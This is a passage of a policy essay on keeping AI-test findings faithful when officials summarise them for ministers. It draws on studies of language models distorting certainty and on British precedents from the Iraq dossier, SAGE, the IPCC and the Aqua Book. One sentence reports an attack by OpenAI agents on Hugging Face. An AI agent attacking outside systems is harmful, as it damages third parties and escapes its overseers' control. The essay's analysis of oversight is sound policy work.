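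The table gives the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies, on newspaper rewriting.

| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 made sentences sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain. This also distorts findings, and a minister could ignore a solid one because a model had added "may". Most models that Belem and colleagues tested tended instead to make sentences sound more certain. Journalists' own versions of the findings changed certainty in only 23.9% of cases, but the comparison with models is rough because the journalists were not doing the same task under the same conditions.

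Repeated rewriting kept making sentences sound more certain in one of the two fields. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from X-ray reports, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. The X-ray reports contained about three times as many words of doubt, so there were more to lose. A technical report on an AI test is also full of such words, and its findings may go through a summary, a submission and a set of lines to take. If officials used a model at each step and nobody checked the original, more of the doubt could be lost each time.

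#### Instructions and checks

Telling a model to be careful has had mixed results. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty. With these three instructions together, the level of certainty changed in 41.9% of newspaper sentences, down from 64.3%, and the errors leaned less heavily towards overconfidence.

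The two studies also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the lowest setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. Both may be right because they measured different things, but this evidence doesn't justify recommending any single setting to officials.

Polished writing can hide these faults. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate summaries without telling them which were written by humans and which by five recent models. Readers found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but thought those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more coherent. A senior official who clears a submission without reading the technical report can judge whether the submission is coherent but not whether it is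 faithful to the report, and so might approve the worse text.

Checking the figures would catch only some of the errors. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) scored AI summaries of clinical trials from one (worst) to three (best) on six kinds of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55, although the models had been instructed to use only the trial record. Statistical claims averaged 2.73. This is weak evidence because one person scored only 51 summaries, but it fits the invented careless paragraph about o1, in which both percentages were correct but the claim about them was wrong.

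Leaving the checking to another model would also be unsafe. *Generics in science communication*, a 2026 study, found that language models rated sweeping scientific conclusions more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. A model with that tendency could approve "AI models solve hacking challenges" as a fair summary of o1's result.

*Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, a small exploratory comparison from 2026, found that AI and human summaries had similar errors, but that the AI summaries more often assessed the quality of the study. An official who knows little about testing might well leave that assessment out. A model could therefore be useful for listing the limitations in a technical report, even if a person writes the briefing.

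A model's reading of a result also depends on which text officials give it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study covered one model and one publisher. Still, an official who pasted in the web summary of the o1 test would be giving the model a text that leaves out the test's error bars, and no instruction could make the model restore them.

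Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that readers' ability to recover what a summary has removed matters most. Page numbers like those techUK printed would let an official recover what an AI-written briefing left out.

### One finding in three wordings

In late 2024, an official might have wanted to tell a minister whether o1 was better than the best existing model at hacking-competition challenges. o1 solved four challenges that the other model failed, and the other model solved none that o1 failed. By a sign test, the probability that two equally good models would split four such challenges this unevenly is 0.125. This is different from the probability that the two models are equally good.

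To calculate the probability that o1 is better, the official has to assume something about the models before the test. The calculation uses only the challenges that one model solves and the other fails. If the official assumes that every possible share of wins for o1 is equally likely, the probability is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. If the official starts as though the two models had already split 20 such challenges evenly, it is about 79%. The same test result can therefore make it "almost certain" on the British yardstick that o1 is better, or only roughly at the bottom of "highly likely", depending on the starting assumption.

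Neither figure allows for the institutes' warning that the software around the models may have suited some better than others. A cautious official could reasonably settle on "likely" and write, in words only:

> It is likely that o1 is better than the best existing models at hacking-competition challenges, although the evidence is limited.

With numbers only, the official might write:

> o1 solved 18 of 40 hacking-competition challenges, and the best existing models solved 14. We think there is a 65% chance that o1 is better at such challenges.

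With words, numbers and a confidence rating, it would be:

> OpenAI's o1 is likely (55–75%) to be better than the best existing models at hacking-competition challenges. It solved 18 of 40, compared with 14 for the existing models. We have low confidence in this judgement, because the test was small and its software may have suited some models better than others. A longer test of the released version could raise our confidence. The test does not show whether o1's release puts British networks at greater risk.

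The first version is the easiest to read, but readers could disagree about what it means as widely as Kent's colleagues did about the Yugoslavia estimate. In the second, the 65% appears beside two test scores and looks like a third, although an official chose it. The third version avoids both problems and, at 73 words, would fit in the "Issue" section of DWP's template. Its last sentence, which uses neither the yardstick nor a confidence rating, is the one to keep if the minister has time for only one.

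## Checks meant to keep advice faithful to the evidence

The 73-word version of the o1 finding helps a minister only if nobody cuts it before it reaches them. Careful wording can't prevent that, so governments have added checks on the people who edit, approve and present expert advice. Britain introduced several of these checks after its advice on Iraq went wrong.

### The Iraq dossier

In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials who agree intelligence judgements for ministers. Troops who invaded Iraq the following year found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and the government asked Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to review the intelligence.

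Butler's committee reported in July 2004 and printed parts of three JIC assessments alongside the dossier so that readers could compare them. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the later Iraq Inquiry's report that quotes Butler at length, identifies two JIC warnings that the dossier did not state. The JIC had been unsure how much of the ingredients for the nerve agents sarin and VX Iraq held, and therefore how much of each agent it could make. It had also lacked intelligence on where Iraq produced chemical and biological agents. The drafters mentioned that equipment with civilian uses was hard to assess, and they added an opening chapter on how intelligence works. Butler thought the language of that chapter might have made the evidence look firmer instead of explaining its limits.

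He found that the judgements in the dossier went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them, and found no deliberate distortion. An official who checked each sentence against the JIC's papers might therefore have approved the whole document.

The dossier's best-known claim, that Iraq could deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes, had a different fault. Butler said in his statement to the press, included in Acronym's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), that the claim was already unclear in the JIC's own assessment. Comparing the dossier with the assessment would not have exposed the problem, because the drafters had copied the claim faithfully.

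Butler also criticised the decision to publish the dossier in the JIC's name, which led readers to rely on the intelligence more than it justified. He suggested that in future the government could write its own document, ask the JIC to clear the intelligence in it, and publish it without the committee's name. If Number 10 had followed this process for its press release of 30 November 2026, AISI's directors could have asked it to restore the words "highly uncertain", and it would have been clear that the talk of a tipping point was the prime minister's own.

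Brian Jones and his staff in the Defence Intelligence Staff had raised concerns about the dossier before publication. His superiors overruled them because of an intelligence report that these experts never saw. Butler concluded that the concerns were justified and that someone should have shown them the report.

In the UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), ministers listed what they had changed or were about to change:

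- Any future publication would keep the government's case separate from the JIC's assessment.
- Readers across government received a confidential guide to the limits of intelligence.
- A permanent team would challenge the JIC's draft assessments.
- Analysts who disagreed with their superiors could take their concerns to a designated person outside the normal chain of command.
- The agencies could show sensitive reports to more experts when necessary.

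The government also created a professional head of intelligence analysis, the forerunner of the office that now issues the probability yardstick.

A front-page box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence is a smaller change, but it may be the most useful one for AI advice. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC in 2002, told the Iraq Inquiry that every assessment has had one since Butler's report. A minister in a hurry will see the caveats next to the key judgements. But the assessments are secret, so if the government published another dossier, someone would still have to copy the caveats into it.

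Hardly anyone noticed in 2002 that the warnings were missing from the dossier. Butler recalled that people at first found it cautious, "even dull", and Sir Richard Dearlove, then head of MI6, told the inquiry much the same. Readers who haven't seen the original can't tell that a warning is missing, so someone who has read it must do the check before publication.

### Consensus and confidence during Covid-19

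Ministers got most of their scientific advice on Covid-19 from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report by the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined how that advice reached them. After each meeting, a secretariat wrote minutes that gave a single agreed view. The co-chairs, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, approved the minutes before they circulated in government. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modelling group, estimated that reaching a common view added two days at most.

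The minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought this gave ministers too narrow a set of options and could make the scientists look more united than they were. Some minutes rated how certain the advice was, but most did not. Whitty told the inquiry that SAGE should have been more disciplined from the beginning about stating whether its confidence was high or low.

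He and Vallance tried to convey the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister in person. Officials from other departments also sat in on SAGE's meetings and could have challenged the minutes. Hallett pointed out that the briefings helped only people who were there or read a note afterwards, and that it is unclear whether the officials felt able to object.

She still concluded that the consensus method had worked. Jonathan Van-Tam, then one of Whitty's deputies, had told her that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view. That argument is persuasive for SAGE, which drew on more than 350 scientists. AISI is more likely to have too few opinions, since a single team may have run the test and nobody else may know enough to disagree with it.

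For future emergencies, Hallett wanted minutes to state how confident the group is, highlight the uncertainties and explain their causes. She also wanted advisers to set out the options and leave the choice to ministers.

A minister may read a caveat and still not understand it. In June 2020 Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". The next month he wrote that Johnson couldn't grasp doubling times. This is a practical problem for AISI's directors too, because they used a doubling time for cyber tasks in their letter to Burnham. Hallett suggested a short training course in scientific and modelling concepts for decision-makers and officials, including those who handle communications.

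Ministers also confused scenarios with forecasts. A forecast estimates what will happen, whereas a scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and when events turned out differently, some politicians and journalists attacked the modellers for predictions they hadn't made. Many AI tests, such as AISI's July 2026 runs with the cyber filters off, are closer to scenarios, so it would be the same mistake to quote their results as forecasts.

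Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett criticised it for blurring the line between advice and decisions, which were also about jobs, schools and politics, and for implying that scientists had one settled view. She preferred "informed by the science". A minister who claimed to be following AISI on whether to release a model would have even less basis for saying so, because AISI doesn't give an opinion on release.

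SAGE's scientists seldom learned what ministers had done with their work. James Rubin, who chaired its behavioural science group, said advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole". This was demoralising and removed a safeguard, because scientists who never hear how a minister used a finding can't correct a misunderstanding. Hallett called for regular feedback from officials to the advisory groups. In its response, the UK Government acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent and methodical way.

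### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

SAGE's scientists had little control over their advice after they gave it. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors more control. They write a long report and draft a summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then discuss the summary line by line, with authors present, until the governments agree on the text. The authors take part to keep any changes consistent with the full report (IPCC, 2024).

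*Governmental Approval*, a study De Pryck based partly on her own observation of the panel's meetings, describes what happens when a delegation objects to a sentence. The authors defend it or suggest another wording. If a few countries remain unhappy, they step aside with the authors to talk informally. If many do, a formal group may work on the sentence for days. If that fails, the panel can record the disagreement or delete the sentence. In practice the authors have something close to a veto, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the panel to severe criticism.

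This stops governments from attributing false statements to the scientists. It also makes the findings harder for governments to dismiss later, since they approved each line. However, the United States said in 2018 that its approval of one summary was not an endorsement of all the findings.

The approval meeting usually takes a week, or two if it is online. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries and found that all eight had grown, by between 17% and 53%. One summary had 886 changes. The summary's writers made 598 of these before the meeting, after governments sent written comments, and most of those were meant to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. The other 288 came from the meeting. Mach and colleagues classified the changes themselves, and one of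 them, Christopher Field, had held a senior position in the panel, so they may have judged its work kindly. But the count suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from written comments, which are much quicker than a week of negotiation.

The summaries also become less blunt. In one summary from 2014, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, one of the report's authors, called the result "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them", according to National Geographic (2014). Authors can refuse to accept false statements, but they have less power to stop governments from deleting accurate material. They once saved a paragraph on climate justice by threatening to resign, but they can't use that threat often.

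This weakness matters for AI because caveats in the 2024 test results mostly disappeared through deletion. A tester allowed to correct the summary of o1's results but not add to it couldn't have restored the error bars.

Governments can also add caveats for political reasons. De Pryck cites research on the panel's early years that found Saudi Arabia and the United States repeatedly stressing uncertainties in order to delay action. A company that wanted to avoid restrictions on its model could do the same with an AISI finding, so the testers need the right to remove misleading caveats as well as restore missing ones.

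The panel's rules also allow changes to the full report after approval, to keep it consistent with the summary, as long as someone lists them in writing. AISI would be wise never to edit a technical report to match a briefing. If it had to, it would need to list the changes as the panel does, since outsiders find missing caveats by comparing the two texts.

### The Aqua Book

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) sets out the British government's rules for checking analysis before it reaches a decision-maker ("AQuA" is short for "analytical quality assurance"). The first edition came out in 2015, after a Treasury official reviewed the models that departments use. The guidance covers scientific and technical research, so it appears to apply to AISI's tests. It divides the work between four roles. The descriptions of the assurer and approver below are based on *Roles and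 the analytical lifecycle*, a draft chapter without official status.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Commissioner | Asks for the analysis, and agrees the question, the deadline and how much checking it needs |
| Analyst | Does the work, tests it, and records the methods, assumptions and problems |
| Assurer | Checks the work independently and confirms to the approver that it is sound |
| Approver | Scrutinises the work of the other two and confirms that the checking was adequate |

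The Aqua Book requires someone independent of the analyst to check all analysis. It marks requirements like this one with "shall", while officials can depart from a "should" if they explain why. Riskier work needs more checking, such as when the method is new, the analysis is complex or a decision rests heavily on a single piece of work. A pre-deployment test can easily meet all three conditions.

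The Government Analysis Function also separates verification, which checks that the analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. The American cyber test of o1 could pass verification if the testers ran all 40 challenges correctly, but fail validation if the minister wanted to know about hospitals. Analysts can report such limits in an "assurance statement", which is similar to the JIC's box. It briefly describes the checks and should also mention known limitations.

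None of the four roles belongs to the policy official who later rewrites the analysis for a minister. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on the Standards for the Public Use of Statistics* (2025) partly fills this gap by asking analysts to check the facts in press releases and briefings that use their work. Checking facts will catch a wrong percentage, but analysts also have to look for what the writer has left out.

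### What an AI institute has time for

A quick round of tests takes only one to two weeks, so a week of line-by-line negotiation would be far too long. Two days to agree a common view might be reasonable, and a tester can read a two-page submission in minutes.

Getting the testers' approval therefore takes little effort, but a tester can't also be the independent checker that the Aqua Book requires. The tester should check whether a briefing matches the test, and someone who didn't run the test, perhaps from another AISI team or from CAISI, should check whether the test was any good. The 45-minute claim shows why both checks are necessary, since advice can summarise its source faithfully and still be poor because the source was poor.

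A fixed list of caveats, placed beside the finding, would help the people who receive the text later and never meet a tester. To avoid becoming standard text like the closing paragraphs of the 2024 summaries, the list should fix only the headings and make the testers write new entries each time. For the American cyber test of o1, an invented version might be:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and conditions | An early version, tested for a limited time, with at most 100 messages per attempt |
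| Result and comparison | 18 of 40 hacking puzzles, against 14 for the best existing models; chance could explain the gap |
| Likely direction of error | The released model may be more capable than this score suggests |
| What the test cannot show | Whether releasing o1 puts British networks at greater risk |
| What could change the judgement | A longer test of the released version |

Officials would copy these five rows into the submission, any memo to another agency, and the minister's lines to take. The minister wouldn't read the rows aloud but would have them on the same page as the lines.

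Unlike a list, an adviser with direct access to the minister can see when the minister is confused and explain the point again, as Vallance often had to do with Johnson. But relying on one person is risky. Ian Young, the chief scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's health department, was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for its own ministers until he set one up on 27 April. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy first minister, told the inquiry she still didn't know whether her advisers had been giving their own reading of SAGE's work or passing on the views of colleagues in Britain.

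Burnham's office relied on Leung in a similar way until September 2026. It would be safer to give the right to brief the prime minister to a post at AISI, with a named deputy.

### Publishing the advice

All these checks happen inside government, where the person who drops a caveat may be senior to the person who wants to keep it. Publication lets outsiders check too. In early 2020 the government kept SAGE's minutes private, as it had in earlier emergencies, while ministers said they were following advice that the public could not read. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE. The government published the minutes of all SAGE's meetings on 29 May. Vallance told the inquiry that it should have published them from the start.

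The main argument for publication is accountability. If the advice is public, Parliament and the press can tell whether a minister has exaggerated it, and a minister who expects the comparison has a reason not to. The public can also distinguish the advice from the minister's political choice. Publication doesn't always prevent exaggeration, as Number 10's press release about AISI's letter showed, but readers could see the same afternoon what the release had omitted, whereas in the case of Iraq they had to wait almost two years.

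One argument against publication is that advisers become less candid when they expect to be quoted. An official might avoid writing that a minister's preferred policy rests on a weak test, or might add so many qualifications that the paper is useless. Hallett herself wanted scientists to have a "protected space" for giving advice. The objection is stronger for recommendations than for test results, which the institutes have often published without obvious harm.

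Security is a more serious problem. Criminals could use instructions for getting round a safeguard, or a precise account of which weapons questions a model answers well. AISI withheld its biology findings in 2024, presumably for similar reasons. Publication can also put people at risk. Members of SAGE suffered abuse, and Whitty warned that good scientists might refuse to advise if the government published their names. AISI could publish its findings without naming the staff who ran a test.

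Company secrets are the hardest of the three to handle because AISI tests models with the developers' permission. A company that saw the weaknesses of its unreleased model published might refuse access next time, leaving the government with no findings. But the ability to refuse gives a company influence over what the public learns about its product, and it will be tempted to call embarrassing results confidential.

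In her fourth recommendation, Hallett said governments should routinely publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups as soon as possible. She allowed exceptions for reasons such as national security, personal safety and commercial confidentiality. The recommendation covers only a "whole-system civil emergency", so it wouldn't apply to AISI's ordinary work. Even if it did, advice on an unreleased model could fall under two of the exceptions, and officials could use them to withhold nearly everything.

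A workable rule would be for AISI to publish the finding and its list of caveats soon after the model's release. From the end of May 2020, SAGE's papers generally came out within two weeks of each meeting. AISI could withhold the attack methods and the recommendation to the minister, and explain any other omissions. The government should also publish some of its other advice. Hallett noted that publishing SAGE's papers without the economic advice may have made science look like the only influence on ministers. When a model is American, ministers might be considering trade or relations with Washington as much as the test results.

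### Parliamentary scrutiny in 2026

MPs can ask the government for information it hasn't published. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. She also asked how confident the government was that developers' own pre-deployment tests were robust, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

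The question about confidence is good, but a minister could answer it without mentioning any evidence. The evidence would be harder to avoid if the committee also asked what AISI had advised, how confident AISI was, and what would change AISI's view.

Onwurah's other concern was that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would stop him sharing commercially valuable information. Declaring such interests is also a check on advice, because a minister told that a model is safe needs to know who pays the person saying so. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it with her letter.

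The other committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee chaired by Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, twelve days before Burnham read out AISI's letter. The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, several of which directly affect what an official can tell a minister. Britain has no agreed definition of acceptable risk, so the official has no standard to compare a score with. Britain also has no legal power to obtain a model for testing, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to halt a release.

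The committee also warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI found a model's safeguards weak and the developer considered them adequate, AISI could tell the company and the minister, but the company could still release the model. Anthropic did change Fable again after CAISI and the NSA objected, but it was under American export controls at the time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

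When AISI and the company disagree like this, an official who blended their assessments into one moderate sentence would repeat the weakness of SAGE's minutes by hiding the disagreement from the minister. The official should report both assessments and say whether AISI and the company tested the same version, with the same safeguards and for a similar length of time. Sometimes that will explain the difference. If it doesn't, the minister needs to know that the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

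The legislation the committee wants could affect the caveats in AISI's reports. If an AISI finding could stop a release, the developer's lawyers would search the report for every limitation AISI had admitted, and testers might be tempted to admit fewer. The committee also thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable. That would ease the pressure on testers, because AISI could keep describing the evidence while a minister took responsibility for acting on it.

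MPs can't judge whether a minister used the evidence fairly if most of it is secret. Butler's committee faced a similar problem with MI6's sources. It thought Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which can read classified material, should monitor how MI6 checked them. If a few MPs had similar access to AISI's unpublished reports, they could compare the reports with the submissions ministers received.
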